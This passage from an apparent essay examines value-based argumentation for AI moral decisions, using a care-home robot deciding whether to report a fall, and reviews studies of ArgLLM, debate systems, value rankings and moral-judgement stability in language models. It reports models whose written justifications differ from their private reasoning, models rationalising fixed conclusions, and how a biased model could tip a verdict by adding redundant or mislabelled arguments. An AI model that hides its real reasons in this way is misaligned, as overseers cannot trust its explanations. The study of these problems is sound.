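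The method makes verdicts easier to contest. In one example, Mixtral rejected a true claim because of an attacking argument that it had scored at 0.9. A user spotted the fallacy in the argument and lowered its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the strength of an argument on the claim's side can never lower the claim's final score. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) offers the method as an interactive program for any yes-or-no decision, where users can revise the verdict by changing the arguments.

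A newer test, in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026), is less favourable. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of real debates, such as whether a reply changed someone's mind or whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court. Across six datasets, asking the model directly gave 74.4% accuracy, while ArgLLM gave 65.7% or 64.6%, depending on depth.

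Han and colleagues then had the model write arguments from the viewpoint of each actual speaker and used a second model, Perplexity Decider, to supply the starting score. This raised accuracy to 78.4%. Perplexity Decider reached 77.0% without any arguments, so the argument graph added only 1.4 percentage points. These tasks also measure who won, and the winning side in a debate may still be wrong.

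### Arguments about ethics

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) gives values an explicit role. Several copies of OpenAI's o4-mini debate a question, each from an assigned philosophical outlook. Each copy keeps a structured list of claims with strengths from 0 to 1, and no claim can be stronger than the weakest premise it depends on. Another copy, the adjudicator, scores both sides of every exchange for logic and for ethics, and the user sets how much each score counts.

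Suppose a challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, and the defender scores 0.5 and 0.7. The challenger wins by 0.3 if only logic counts, and the defender wins by 0.4 if only ethics counts. If both count equally, the defender leads 0.6 to 0.55, and the exchange is unresolved unless the user accepts a margin that small.

In the main experiment, an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debated whether free will exists, in ten five-round debates per setting. The Empiricist did better when debates were scored on logic alone or on both logic and ethics. When they were scored only on ethics, using a duty-based standard, the Supernaturalist won with similar arguments. Giovannelli and Kent take this as evidence that the adjudicator's values largely determine a debate's outcome.

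The result also shows a danger of wishful thinking. Changing the weight on ethics changed the answer to whether free will exists, which is not obviously a question about what anyone should do. Bench-Capon gave fact the highest rank to prevent this. Giovannelli and Kent also ran debates on AI rights and on genetically modifying future generations, but only one of each.

The closest test in medical ethics is in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* by Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), who wrote 103 short reasoning problems, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one, a patient refuses a simple treatment that would save her life, but a high fever has left her severely confused. The principles are to respect autonomy and to promote wellbeing, and the conclusion to justify is that the doctor should treat her. The explanation is that a refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but a confused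 refusal does not express an autonomous decision, so only the reason to treat remains.

Their pipeline has no ranking of values and uses a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, where ArgLLM uses a formula.

1. A model translates the premises, the explanation and the conclusion into logical formulas.
2. The prover checks that the premises and explanation do not contradict each other, and then tries to derive the conclusion from them.
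3. If the proof fails, the model sees the step that failed and rewrites the explanation, up to three times.

GPT-4o had the best result, 80 of the 103 problems (77.7%), with a logic in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Farjami and colleagues also tested an early DeepSeek model. Both models did poorly with standard first-order logic.

A success means that the explanation proves the conclusion the researchers supplied, which may be wrong. If they had supplied the conclusion that the doctor should respect the refusal, the model could have added that a doctor must honour even a confused refusal, and the proof might well have succeeded. People rationalise in the same way, by rewriting an explanation until it supports a fixed conclusion. A VAF at least leaves the conclusion open until the solver has run, although the arguments the model writes may already be biased towards one.

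Neither group compared its system with the same model answering moral questions directly, so there is no evidence yet that the formal step improves moral verdicts. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) did compare a simpler intervention with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using four models from three companies and 100 everyday dilemmas. With ordinary reasoning, up to 31% of a model's answers named no more than one person with a stake in the outcome, and up to 72% expressed no uncertainty before choosing. The intervention told the models, before deciding, to name a protagonist, list the stakeholders, project consequences two steps ahead and state what was uncertain. The first failure then fell below 1%, and the second to between 1% and 24%.

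This matters for the missing-argument problem, since a model that considers only the daughter will probably not write the argument Silence. A prompt can greatly reduce such omissions without any formal argumentation. But the figures measure whether an answer mentions the other people, and a model can list the resident as a stakeholder and still leave out her best argument.

### Could the model replace the solver?

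If models could work out on their own which arguments survive a debate, the solver would be unnecessary. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. They took debates containing 325 arguments in all from an online encyclopedia of pros and cons and the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. They gave the models the text without the graph of attacks and supports, and had the models rank the arguments by strength. They then compared these rankings with those of a formal method similar to ArgLLM's, which used the graph.

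A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. With a plain request, the correlation averaged 0.11 on both sets of debates. After three worked examples with step-by-step analysis, it rose to 0.46 on the encyclopedia debates and 0.35 on the play. Within the play, it was 0.43 on the shortest act, which has 11 arguments, and 0.33 and 0.28 on the two longer acts.

These are 2024 models, and current ones may do much better. The low scores may be due to the formal method, which started every argument at the same strength, so a model that sensibly judged one argument better than another would lose points. The models may also have misread which arguments attacked which. If that is the main cause, adding a solver would not help, because the models would give it the wrong graph.

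### How good are the arguments, and how stable?

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how much moral verdicts depend on presentation. They collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and rewrote each one in several ways without changing the underlying conflict. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of the models' own disagreement from one run to the next (4% to 13%). Rewriting the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

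The form of the question mattered even more. Across three ways of asking, one of which gave no instructions, a model reached the same verdict in only 35.7% of cases. Some of that disagreement may come from the extra model that sorted the free-form replies into verdicts.

The study measured verdicts, not lists of arguments. But a model that blames a different person when the narrator changes may well produce different arguments too. A nurse's care-home log could then lead to a different graph from the resident's account of the same fall, and the solver would process either graph without raising an error.

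Some models' arguments also seem to be partly for show. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, Ministral 8B and four Qwen3 models. One was the Heinz dilemma, which closely resembles Hal's case and involves a man who considers stealing a drug that could save his wife. Other models sorted the answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

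About 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of people's, and the stage depended little on the dilemma. Some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. This mismatch is more worrying than the constant appeal to principles, which is not a fault in itself. Reasons and choices were strongly associated overall, so the mismatch was a weakness of particular models.

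*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) used Walton's argument schemes to question models more closely. The researchers gave 200 ambiguous dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Mistral Large 2512 and Llama 3.3. A judge model identified the scheme behind each answer and asked its critical questions, and two judge models scored the replies. Of the scored defences, 18.2% received at least one failing score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for two-thirds of these. Most failures came from models weakening their claims under questioning, which can be a reasonable response to a good objection. Only 2.1% of the defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the models tested, but they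 agreed on 89.6% of the pass-or-fail decisions.

Encouragingly for value-based argumentation, about 72% of the models' private reasoning used value-based practical reasoning, the kind of argument that Atkinson's scheme describes. In the justifications they gave to the reader, that share was 67%, while the share of arguments from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. Each model with readable reasoning changed schemes between its private reasoning and its justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. A pipeline that takes its arguments from the final answer may therefore collect reasons other than those that led the model to its verdict.

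ArgLLM's defenders can reply that this doesn't matter, since the formula computes the verdict from the written arguments and they are the real reasons for it. That is true of the calculation, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote those arguments and gave them those scores. A model may produce both to fit an answer it has already reached.

Training a model to argue better may not solve the problem. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Google's Gemma-4 4B on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for those it judged best. Before this training, the model compared pairs of human-written arguments. When its answer was consistent, it picked the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time.

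| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model used "must" and "should" more and hedged less. It was more decisive and consistent, but no better at resisting a one-sided story and slightly worse on the only test with a correct answer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, and larger ones may respond differently to the same training.

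They also used a solver to check that each dilemma was genuine, meaning that each of its two duties could be fulfilled on its own but no action could fulfil both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out, citing Bench-Capon, that the check cannot express that one duty outweighs the other. The model therefore had to resolve every dilemma by its own judgement, a step that a VAF assigns to the audience's ranking.

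### Does the formal step remove the model's own values?

A model would be a poor source of the ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that swapping the order of two options usually changed how five models ranked moral values. Using the home's ranking also removes one source of the model's influence, but that ranking applies only to arguments that the model has written and labelled. Giovannelli and Kent make a similar concession about their own system. Setting the weight on ethics to zero removes its direct influence, but the values the model acquired in training still affect how it argues and scores.

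How easily those values affect the verdict depends on the formal method. In the ArgLLM example, the claim that the robot should tell the daughter ended at 0.6, with one argument on each side. Suppose a model biased towards privacy adds a second objection, that telling her would embarrass the resident, and also scores it 0.6. The second objection largely repeats the first, but together they have a strength of 1 – 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which exceeds the health argument's 0.8. The claim drops to 0.48 and the robot stays silent. This could not happen in Freedman and colleagues' tests, which allowed only one attacker and one supporter for each argument, but it could in a system that lets the model add any number of arguments.

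In a VAF that ranks health first, adding privacy objections has no effect, but labelling a claim a fact can change the result. A model biased towards privacy could write "the daughter could do nothing useful tonight", call it a fact and defeat Tell in every home. The home should therefore check the factual arguments first. Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking every argument to the passage of text it came from. A manager could then find a mention of a nurse in the log but nothing about what the daughter could do.

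This check catches invented arguments but not missing ones. The resident might notice a missing argument if she saw the graph, but the robot has to act at night, perhaps before anyone has looked at the graph. The home could combine arguments from several models, but Kasat and colleagues found that models answer very different dilemmas in much the same style, so they may also overlook the same things. Another option is to make the model go through Atkinson's seventeen critical questions before the solver runs. Question 9, about demoting another value, should prompt the model to write Breach if it has forgotten the resident's privacy. Henselmans and colleagues' results suggest that current models can usually answer such questions sensibly, but the study did not test whether the questions bring out arguments that the model had missed.

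## Does ranking values solve the weighing problem or only move it?

If the care home does not let a language model rank its values, it has to get the ranking from somewhere else. This raises the main objection to value-based argumentation, which is that it never weighs anything. Given the arguments, their values, the attacks and a ranking, a program deletes some attacks and works out which arguments stand. People made all the moral judgements when they prepared those inputs. A manager who did not know whether health should outrank privacy still does not know after adopting the method, but now has a diagram that makes her guess look like a calculation.

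Defenders accept that the program is mechanical. They and their critics disagree about whether people make better choices about its inputs when they have to make each choice separately and write it down.

### What the modeller decides

The modeller begins by choosing the values, a step Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat as part of formulating the problem. A value that is not on the list cannot affect the result, which is why nobody in the 2008 insulin model could object that Hal was stealing.

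Psychology offers ready-made lists of values, such as the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists and defines them. Neither health nor privacy is among the ten. Health might come under security, which covers the safety of the self, and privacy under self-direction, which covers independent thought and action. But security also covers stable relationships, so it could support either telling the daughter or keeping her mother's trust. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Security lies opposite self-direction, so the theory predicts that health and privacy will conflict if they are placed this way, but not which should take priority.

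Abraham Maslow's hierarchy ranks needs from basic to higher, but it is a theory of what motivates people, and the needs people feel most urgently are not always the ones that matter most morally. There are also many alternatives. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 28 value systems containing 332 separate values, so a modeller who turns to psychology still has to choose a system.

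Next the modeller gives each argument a value, and people may disagree about this too. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues let each agent judge for itself how far a proposition promotes or violates a value, whereas in a VAF all audiences share one assignment of values to arguments.

Labelling arguments with values and ranking those values can settle a case. In an example from *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), a customer wants a refund for payments that the customer did not authorise. The bank can argue that the customer carelessly shared the login details, and this argument is labelled with the value of due diligence. The customer's main argument is labelled with customer protection, which ranks first, so the customer wins. The ranking is justified by the rule that a bank must refund unauthorised payments at once, even if it has met all its own obligations, so the ranking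 already contains the verdict it is meant to explain.

The list of attacks matters most when values tie. Suppose the managers rank health and privacy equally. Tell and Silence attack each other, and the modeller may add one-way objections to either, such as Breach (telling would break a confidence) or Neglect (silence could leave an injury untreated).

| Objections on the list | Result if health and privacy tie |
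|---|---|
| None | A tie between telling and staying silent |
| Breach | Stay silent |
| Neglect | Tell |
| Breach and Neglect | Neither action is acceptable |

No argument attacks the objections, so they always succeed when the values are tied. The modeller can therefore decide the case by listing an objection to one action and forgetting the objection to the other. Under a strict ranking, all four lists give the same answer, so the home is safer from this mistake if it has ranked the values strictly.

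In the road-deaths model, Atkinson and Bench-Capon rank life above freedom and freedom above compliance because this "would seem to be" a reasonable order. They rank the budget above life because they treat it as a hard constraint. Read literally, this describes a government that cares more about money than about lives, but they only mean that it cannot afford to educate motorists. If so, the modeller should remove education from the available actions. If the government could afford it by cutting something else, the ranking hides a political choice. A home that puts health first may also not intend what its ranking implies, as in the case of the stumble, where a tiny gain in health outranked a large loss of privacy.

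### Orders taken from past decisions

One way to avoid inventing an order of values is to infer it from earlier decisions. Bench-Capon and Sartor (2003) do this for courts in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*. Each factor in a case favours one side, because deciding for that side when the factor is present serves some value. If a precedent has factors on both sides, its outcome shows which factors the court preferred, and therefore which values.

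They try this on the three wild-animal cases, treating the fishermen's case, *Young*, as undecided. The values are clear law, property and productivity. In *Keeble*, the duck hunter won although he had not yet caught the ducks, so another value outweighed the need for a clear rule about possession, and the parties in *Young* can disagree about which one.

| Reading of the cases | What *Keeble* shows | Preference added without a precedent | Winner in *Young* |
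|---|---|---|---|
| The duck hunter won because he was earning a living | Productivity ranks above clear law | None | Fisherman |
| The duck hunter won because he was earning a living on his own land | Productivity and property together rank above clear law | Clear law ranks above productivity | Rival |
| The duck hunter won because he was earning a living, but in *Young* the rival was earning one too | Productivity ranks above clear law | Productivity and clear law together rank above productivity alone | Rival |

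The same precedents therefore support ranking clear law either below or above productivity. Bench-Capon and Sartor call a preference arbitrary if no precedent supports it and it only helps one side win the current case. They regard the added preference in the last row as less arbitrary than the one above it, since serving two values is usually better than serving one of them. Berman and Hafner thought the judges in *Young* reasoned this way.

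Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest comparing such theories by how many cases they explain, whether they are consistent and how simple they are. New cases also help us compare them. Suppose a man who earns his living by catching ducks is disturbed on common land. If he wins, there is no reason to think that owning the pond mattered in *Keeble*. But people still choose what goes into a theory. In *Reasoning With Legal Cases as Theory Construction*, Chorley and Bench-Capon (2003) ran experiments on the method and first asked which cases to select and how many factors to include.

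A precedent can also go out of date when nobody's values have changed. Hunting once added to a country's productivity, but in an industrial country it may lower productivity by driving away hikers and tourists. Bench-Capon and Sartor propose attaching dates to the links between factors and values, so that a theory can explain why courts decided similar cases differently at different times.

A care home could apply the method to its own log. If staff told families about every blow to the head but not about stumbles, that would suggest one or more ways of ordering the values. But unlike a judge, the home has no duty to follow its past decisions, which may reflect habit or which families complained most. Bench-Capon and Sartor accept that anyone who rejects the community's values has left legal argument for "the realms of politics and general morality", which is where the home's managers start.

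### A principle learned from ethicists

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson use a program to learn a principle from the judgements of ethicists. They call a machine that acts on such a principle a value-driven agent, and their example is a robot that looks after an elderly person. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) uses arguments to explain what the robot does.

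1. Ethicists consider cases with two possible actions. The program learns from cases where they agree about which duties are at stake, how far each action satisfies or violates them, and which action is better.
2. For each case, the program subtracts one action's score on each duty from the other's.
3. From these differences it learns a set of clauses. Each clause gives a minimum difference for every duty, and one action is better than another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The minimums start as low as possible, and the program raises them only to rule out preferences that the ethicists rejected.
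4. When the robot is at work, it reduces what it senses to a list of true-or-false facts. A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, turns these into scores for each action. The robot then does whichever action the principle ranks first.

The care robot's principle has seven duties and ten clauses. In one example, the robot has reminded the patient to take her medication and she has refused. The table gives scores for four actions, on a scale from –2 (a serious violation) to 2. It leaves out three duties on which all four actions score 0.

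| Action | Staying ready | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | –1 | –1 |
| Notify the overseer now | 0 | 1 | –1 | –2 |
| Look for another task | –1 | –1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge its battery | 1 | –1 | –1 | 0 |

The robot warns her. Warning her ranks above notifying the overseer because it interferes less with her autonomy and is otherwise the same. It also ranks above looking for another task, under a clause that requires a gain of at least 1 on preventing harm and a loss of no more than 2 on doing good.

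The system turns these comparisons into arguments. Each action that satisfies some duty gets an argument in its favour, and the clauses supply the attacks, such as "do not charge the battery, because warning her prevents more harm". Nothing attacks the argument for warning her, so the system accepts it. Liao and the Andersons prove that the accepted actions are exactly the ones the principle would choose, a guarantee that a language model's explanation lacks.

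They designed the principle partly to avoid ranking values. They criticise earlier work for assuming a complete order of values, which they think is unlikely to exist, and for choosing its values without consulting ethicists. But for harm and autonomy, the robot has learned something very close to a ranking. The clause that made it warn the patient sets the minimum difference in autonomy at –4, the lowest possible, so it allows any loss of autonomy. No clause lets a gain in autonomy make up for more harm.

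The –4 may mean that the ethicists thought preventing harm always matters more. It may also mean that nobody gave them a case with a large loss of autonomy and a small gain in safety, since the program raises a minimum only when a case requires it. The patient cannot learn which is true from the explanation, because it ends with the clause. Liao and the Andersons admit that they have not yet represented the connection between the principle and the cases it came from.

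Learning a ranking from cases has an advantage over writing one directly, because ethicists find it easier to agree about particular cases than about abstract rankings. However, the program learns only from cases they agree on, so the robot has to extrapolate to the cases that divide them, where a designer most needs help.

### Values that change from case to case

Atkinson and Wyner describe values as holding across situations, which makes it possible to rank them once and reuse the ranking. Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher known for defending moral particularism, denies that reasons work this way. A consideration that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library.

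Similarly, the resident's wish for secrecy is usually a reason to say nothing, but it becomes a reason to tell someone if she is hiding her falls because a carer has threatened her.

An AATS+V can represent part of this because it attaches values to steps between states. The modeller can mark the same message as harming her privacy in one state and protecting her in another. The home could also use a different ranking in each kind of situation. *From Contexts to Values* gives the example of a safety argument that defeats a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning.

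Even with separate rankings, every argument for health must fare the same way against every argument for privacy in any one situation. Suppose the robot could tell a doctor about the fall or tell the whole family, and both would help the resident's health. A manager may think this justifies breaking her confidence to tell the doctor but not the family. To represent this, the modeller has to split privacy into privacy from doctors and privacy from relatives. If the modeller keeps splitting values to fit each new judgement, the ranking becomes a list of those judgements.

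Each extra situation also makes a pattern harder for value rankings to reproduce. In the tests in *From Contexts to Values*, value rankings could reproduce only 0.18% of random patterns with three arguments and four situations.

Particularism is a stronger objection to the claim that a ranking of values captures morality than to using such a ranking in a machine. Residents can plan around a robot whose priorities they know, and a home may reasonably accept some wrong answers in return for that predictability. The home then needs a person who can overrule the robot when the ranking gives a wrong answer.

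### Goods that nobody can rank

Some philosophers think that certain goods have no correct order. Joseph Raz proposed a test for this. Suppose neither of two options is better than the other. If they are equal, a small improvement to one should make it the better option. If it does not, they were not equal, and Raz concludes that they are incomparable.

Suppose the managers cannot say whether telling the daughter is better than staying silent. The daughter then promises not to press for closer supervision, which makes telling her a little better than before. If the managers are still undecided, the two options were not equal to begin with. Ruth Chang explains such cases differently, arguing that the options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

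Bench-Capon and Sartor raise the same doubt about their own method, asking whether values might be "simply incommensurable". They compare two ways of ranking sets of values. Henry Prakken's approach always ranks the set with the most important unshared value higher, so every comparison has an answer, though perhaps not one people would accept. Jaap Hage's approach leaves some sets unranked.

A VAF can also leave two values unranked, but this produces the same tie as ranking them equally. The framework therefore cannot distinguish equal values from incomparable ones, though it does not impose an order on them. A weighted sum always imposes an order because it makes any two actions comparable. If their scores are equal, any improvement to one, however small, makes it the preferred action.

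The robot still has to act. Chang thinks people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to pursue it. This is a reasonable account of how an audience forms its ranking, but it works best when people choose for themselves. The resident can commit herself to privacy, though it is much less clear that a manager can do so for her.

### How far the replies go

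Defenders can answer that some verdicts hold under every ranking. But which verdicts do so still depends on how the arguments are labelled and which arguments are included, and in the road-deaths debate no policy held under every ranking.

Their better answer is that people can read a ranking and dispute it. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) includes a way to measure how much each value contributes to a disagreement between audiences, so a home could find out whether its managers and residents are divided over privacy or over cost. Bench-Capon and Sartor similarly argue that having to write down preferences that no precedent supports shows exactly where two sides differ.

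Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe Parmenides, a public web tool that presents a government policy as an argument about the situation, the action, its goal and the values it serves. Opponents of a policy may doubt the facts, doubt that the policy would work, or reject its values, and the tool records which. But its designers left out the critical questions that challenge parts of the model. In a later tool, which Atkinson and Wyner describe, citizens build their own proposal from menus that the program generates from the model, so the menus will lack any value the modeller forgot.

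People can give reasons for a ranking, but those reasons may also conflict, and then somebody has to choose among them. The objection is therefore right that the method does not tell anyone which value matters more, but it goes too far in treating the relocation of that choice as no improvement. Without a ranking, a night nurse or an engineer's training data would determine how far privacy yields to health each time a resident falls. A ranking lets the home decide beforehand, somebody can sign the decision, and it applies to residents the managers like and to those they don't.

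This defence works much better for the ranking than for the labels and the attacks. The modeller chooses those again for each new problem, and residents rarely see the choices. The ranking is the easiest choice to check, and some critics concentrate on it, but the others can matter more. The two insulin models, for example, disagreed mainly because one had no argument about Carla buying more insulin.

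### Priorities inside a trained model

If the home leaves the weighing to a trained model, the model's priorities will affect what happens after a fall, but nobody will have written them down. Researchers in 2026 tried to measure such priorities and found that the results depended on the method.

Dong and colleagues built 4,335 tasks in which an agent has to use software tools and two values conflict. A model judged each agent's behaviour, and the researchers worked out a ranking of values from the results. They tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions. The priorities in a model's answers differed markedly from those in its behaviour as an agent.

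The software that gives the model tools and instructions also changed its priorities, and written instructions for particular skills changed them more. On one list of everyday values, privacy was in the bottom two for all 14 models, while family loyalty was in the top two for ten of them. The list does not compare privacy with health after a fall, but a care home that let one of these agents decide whether to tell a resident's daughter about a fall should expect it to lean towards telling her.

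Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared ten models' answers to a 40-item questionnaire with their responses to 1,440 dilemmas. Tradition and benevolence, which means caring for people close to oneself, were relatively more important in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for all ten models. Conformity and power were less important for nine. Part of the difference may come from how the values were measured, since the models rated themselves on the questionnaire while GPT-4o scored their responses to the dilemmas. But GPT-4o's scores agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other.

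The researchers also asked the models to take a side, for instance by arguing about surveillance as a security official or as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the scores moved as the instructions implied. This suggests that whoever writes the prompt strongly influences which value ranks highest. It is only weak evidence that the models lack stable values, because people can also argue for a position they were assigned. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews earlier studies with a similar result, including one in which priorities shifted between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

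Other evidence suggests that models also have settled tendencies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most of the models were further from the closest national group than any two national groups were from each other. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the population of any country. They also report that models change their answers from one run to the next but resist correction. Their example of this instability is an emoji prediction test, which has little to do with moral priorities.

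A written ranking does not change with the wording of a question, but the judgments of the people who write it might. Managers who put privacy first in a meeting may put health first when a resident is lying on the floor, much as players in the dictator game became more or less generous depending on who started with the money. The home should therefore try out its ranking on realistic cases before adopting it. A home that relies on a trained model also needs to test the model inside the robot's own software, on the robot's own tasks, and test it again whenever the supplier changes the model or the software.
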